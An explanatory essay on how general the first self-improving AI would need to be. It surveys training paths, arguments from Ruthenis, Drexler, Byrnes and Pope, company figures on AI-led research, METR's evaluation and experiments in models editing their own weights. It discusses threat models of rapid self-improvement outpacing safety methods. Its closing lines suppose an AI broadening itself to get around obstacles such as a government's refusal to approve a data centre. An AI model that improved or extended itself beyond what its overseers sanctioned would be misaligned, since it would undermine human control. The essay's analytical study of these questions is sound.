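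### Which domains does AI research need?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into two broad categories. Engineering includes writing code, setting up the computing infrastructure and overseeing training. Research includes deciding which ideas to test. Together they draw on several domains:

- programming, including finding faults in very large systems;
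- enough mathematics and statistics to tell a real improvement from noise;
- judgement about which experiments are worth the computing time, which researchers often call taste;
- some knowledge of every subject the successor is meant to be good at, or another way to check its answers;
- dealing with people and organisations, to obtain chips, data and money.

The AI itself needs less of this when people do more of the work. If a company's staff choose the goals, check the medical answers and buy the chips, an AI that only programs well can speed up the work a great deal. An AI working without them would need nearly everything on the list.

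Cunningham and colleagues build this distinction into an economic model. "Narrow" capabilities help make AI training more efficient, while "broad" ones are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research, so progress could accelerate in programming and mathematics without accelerating in law or management. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in every field.

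But when AI can improve only part of the work, the rest can soon limit progress. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and even infinite efficiency would reduce it only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress stalls until AI can help with the other process too.

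People at Anthropic now can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company could hire more reviewers or train Claude to review. Each time it trains Claude to take over the slowest part of the work, it adds to what a self-improving AI has to be able to do. AI research may therefore require more generality from an AI as people do less of it, even if it requires little at first.

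### Three training paths

The generality of the first self-improving AI will probably depend most on its training path, the sequence of data, tasks and rewards that gives it its abilities.

| Training path | What it learns from | Likely breadth at first | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training on AI research | Research problems with answers a computer can check | Little beyond programming, mathematics and experiments | Everything else, including the uses of its own work |
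| Broad pretraining, then research tasks | A large share of human writing, then checkable tasks | Far more than AI research needs | Work that is hard to check, such as choosing problems |
| Brain-like learning with built-in drives | Its own experience, guided by inborn rewards | Few skills, but able to learn almost anything | Slow to become useful |

Minimal generality most plausibly applies to the narrow path, where an AI is trained only on AI research. The regression experiments suggest that a network trained on too few research problems would recall techniques it had already learned, while one trained on enough variety could learn a general method within AI research. In either case, its training wouldn't require it to learn anything about kinship or contract law.

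The main difficulty is getting enough practice. Programs can teach themselves chess because each game takes almost no computing. A million training experiments that each use one chip for an hour would take 10,000 chips about four days. If each experiment needs 1,000 chips for a week, a million of them would take the same 10,000 chips more than 1,900 years. The system would therefore have to learn mostly from small experiments, whose results can be misleading about large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress has cut the computing needed for early training by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale but 2.5 at the scale of the largest models. A system that practised only on small models might never discover some of the most valuable improvements.

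Leading companies use the second path. They first train a language model to predict text on every subject people write about, then train it on programming, mathematics and research. Its breadth comes from the first stage, before anyone asks it to do AI research. Such a model may be no more general than its *training* required, since predicting all that text is a very broad task, but it is much more general than *self-improvement* requires.

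On the brain-like path, developers would write a general learning method and a small set of drives, along the lines of Byrnes's model of the brain. Curiosity might keep the system exploring, and a drive to satisfy its teachers might direct it towards useful subjects. When new, such a system could be worse than a child at nearly everything yet have the broadest potential of the three, because a compact learning method needn't specify which subjects it can learn. If its drives rewarded only research results, it might never use most of that potential. Today's research agents are language models, so they provide little evidence about this path.

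### Would surplus computing carry it far past the minimum?

Ruthenis expects the first general AI to be much more capable than a minimal one. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he argues that language models already have "instincts" far more advanced than any animal's, even though developers have barely trained them to pursue goals. He calls this an agency overhang. Once developers find a way to reward general intelligence even slightly, he expects it to arise in a system with far more computing power and training than it needs. The system could then go from barely general to strongly superhuman within a few steps of one training run.

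A serious objection to the idea that the first success will be barely good enough is that a company can train a new kind of system on the largest computer it owns at the first attempt, whereas a species' brain takes many generations to grow much larger. The objection concerns power more than breadth, since Ruthenis thinks all general minds are equally general in principle.

Spare computing power may be less available than Ruthenis assumes. In a trained network, the existing skills already use the weights, and gradient descent would have to reassign those weights a little at a time. Ruthenis allows that the general part might start out weak. He suggests that developers could then try to detect when it forms, stop the training and study a weak version, though he says the tools this would require for examining networks don't yet exist.

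A commenter on his essay raised another possibility, that the threshold is real but so low that neural networks crossed it decades ago, which would mean no jump is still to come.

Events since he wrote in 2023 count somewhat against the strong version. Developers have trained language models heavily to complete long tasks on their own, which creates at least a slight incentive to pursue goals. The models have become much better at such tasks over several generations, and no single training run has produced the leap he describes. He could answer that these systems still only fill in templates and that the real change hasn't happened yet, which may be true but makes the prediction harder to test.

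### Could many specialised services do the work?

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether there will be a first self-improving AI at all. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that AI research consists of many separate tasks, and that companies will automate them one by one. One service might propose network designs, another write code, and others run tests or look for faults. Together they could speed up AI research until it needed very little human labour, without any single system that understood the whole process or had the goal of improving itself.

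Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. It would be general because some services could develop new ones. If someone needed a system for diagnosing crop diseases, the development services would build it. On this view, the first self-improving AI would need very little generality, since each part could be as narrow as its own task.

The main argument against him is that the tasks depend on each other more than a list of them suggests. A researcher who sees an odd test result may realise that the code is wrong, or that the whole idea was mistaken. Passing work between narrow services loses much of the context, so a company that used one broad system might get better results. Broad models are also convenient, because a company can train one and use it for many jobs.

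So far, companies have split work among AI agents, as Drexler proposed, but without using a separate specialised system for each job. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. These agents have limited jobs but run on broad language models. Specialised services could still replace them if they proved much cheaper to run.

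### How far does the comparison with evolution go?

Much of the argument that the first self-improving AI would start out minimally general relies on the example of humans. Byrnes and another researcher, Quintin Pope, each give reasons to think that AI development differs from evolution in the ways that matter to this argument.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes objects that evolution searched blindly for a genome that would build a brain able to learn, whereas he expects programmers to write the learning method themselves, much as they wrote the rules of gradient descent. If he is right, the pressures that kept evolved minds near the minimum, such as the need for each small change to help immediately, wouldn't apply to the learning method.

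But language models fit his picture only partly. People wrote gradient descent, and transformers trained with it acquired an ability to learn in context that nobody had programmed. Natural selection similarly produced brains that learn. Gradient descent was much faster than natural selection, though, and had human writing to learn from, so it is doubtful how far the resemblance goes.

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) attributes the sudden rise in human power to culture, which let people pass on knowledge that had mostly died with each generation. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted leap in AI ability that safety methods fail to keep up with.) Pope argues that AI has no comparable limit to overcome, because training stores what a model learns directly in its weights, and each new model can learn from everything that people and earlier models have written.

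His explanation of the human case fits the evidence that civilisation came long after modern brains. It's less clear that AI has no blockage left. After a task, a language model usually keeps little of what it found out, apart from notes and records. Companies can use those records to train the next model, so some of what one model learns can already be passed on. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow research system could discover a way for models to learn efficiently and update their weights while in use. This might have an effect something like culture's.

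Byrnes replied differently in a 2025 review of the debate, arguing that humans developed science and technology without anyone to copy, whereas today's models have benefited from knowledge that humans had already produced. A system that could learn as humans did might keep advancing after it had learned all it could from human data.

The human case shows that selection for ordinary tasks can produce a broad mind. It is poor evidence that the first self-improving AI will be narrow or weak, because food supply, slow genetic change and the loss of each generation's learning limited human minds in ways that they don't limit AI.

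### What AI systems contribute to AI research

The most prominent evidence comes from companies' measurements of how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction on more than 90% of the work. Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

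These figures are self-reported. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. A share of the work is also different from a share of the progress, because if the remaining tasks include choosing what to build, people could do little of the labour but still make most of the important decisions. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports a similar contrast at Google, where AI writes over 75% of production code but only 11.9% of proposed code changes involve very little human interaction.

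OpenAI's claim is also self-reported. In September it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set the priorities. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on an internal index of self-improvement, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. It hasn't published all the questions or how it weights them, so the score doesn't show how close the model is to improving itself.

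Tests of models' research ability show weaknesses in more than one part of the work. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it found problems with both taste and execution. In the companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Taste is hard to check automatically, but a computer can often check whether a bug fix works, so difficulty of checking probably doesn't fully explain these weaknesses.

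METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had more access. *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, describes METR's 11-week evaluation, which drew on confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It estimated that AI might be responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that the figure was uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

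This is stronger evidence than the companies' own percentages because it concerns results. But faster progress doesn't have to feed on itself. A company with better tools might simply go 1.9 times as fast from then on. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each gain in ability has to speed up research enough to produce a larger gain next time. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product:

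return to research × e × 6.5 > 1

Here e is how much one extra point on the Epoch index raises research effort, and 6.5 is an estimate of how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes both triple each year, which makes the return 1, so e has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

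They take the actual value from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is about 9%, compounded, for each of the 16 points gained since early 2025, because 1.09^16 is about 4. They conclude that progress isn't yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger. They think the engineers' estimate is probably too high.

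The conclusion is fragile. Their paper also cites an estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, counting every stage of training. If ten replaces three and everything else stays the same, the requirement falls from 15% to about 7%, below their 9%. They call the calculation very rough, and its main use may be to identify what companies would have to measure.

Small experiments in direct self-modification have also had limited success. AIDE², a research agent, ran unattended for eight days and found seven successive improvements to the software around its language model. These also helped on tasks it hadn't seen, but nobody has shown that the improved version is better at making further improvements.

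In November 2026, researchers at six American universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of its own weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) says the model's best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

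In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) surveys the wider field and finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later changes. The surveyed studies don't establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

None of these systems is a complete self-improving AI. But they suggest that if development continues on the same path, the first one would probably know a great deal that AI research never required. Some of the abilities it needs for that research would also be among its weakest, so "minimally general" would describe it poorly.

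### Why a minimal start need not last

Even if the first self-improving AI were narrow, its successor could be much more general, because AI research, unlike most specialties, can produce ability in other domains. A beaver that gets better at building dams only gets better dams. But human AI researchers who know no medicine have trained models that diagnose illnesses, given suitable data and a way to check the answers. An AI that was good only at AI research could likewise train a successor with abilities it lacked.

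Yudkowsky explains how such growth could differ from anything in human history. Culture has grown faster and faster while human brains have stayed almost the same, which he calls weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, the gains also make the improver better at finding further gains.

How far self-improvement goes depends on how many further improvements each one makes possible. If each improvement leads to half of another on average, one initial improvement produces two in total, counting itself (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If the average is nine-tenths, the total is ten. If it is one or more, the total has no fixed limit as long as the average stays there. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that improvements become harder to find as capability rises, and that each one takes time to make research more productive. If each round raises research productivity by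 20%, a year of work raises it by 20% when a round takes a year, but multiplies it by almost nine when a round takes a month.

A self-improving AI wouldn't automatically become more general as it became more powerful. A system that measured its success only by programming tests could become extremely good at them and remain poor at everything else, especially tasks whose answers a computer can't check. Its developers would have commercial reasons to broaden it. The system might also have reason to broaden itself if the next obstacle to better AI was a shortage of electricity, a flawed medical dataset or a government's refusal to approve a data centre.
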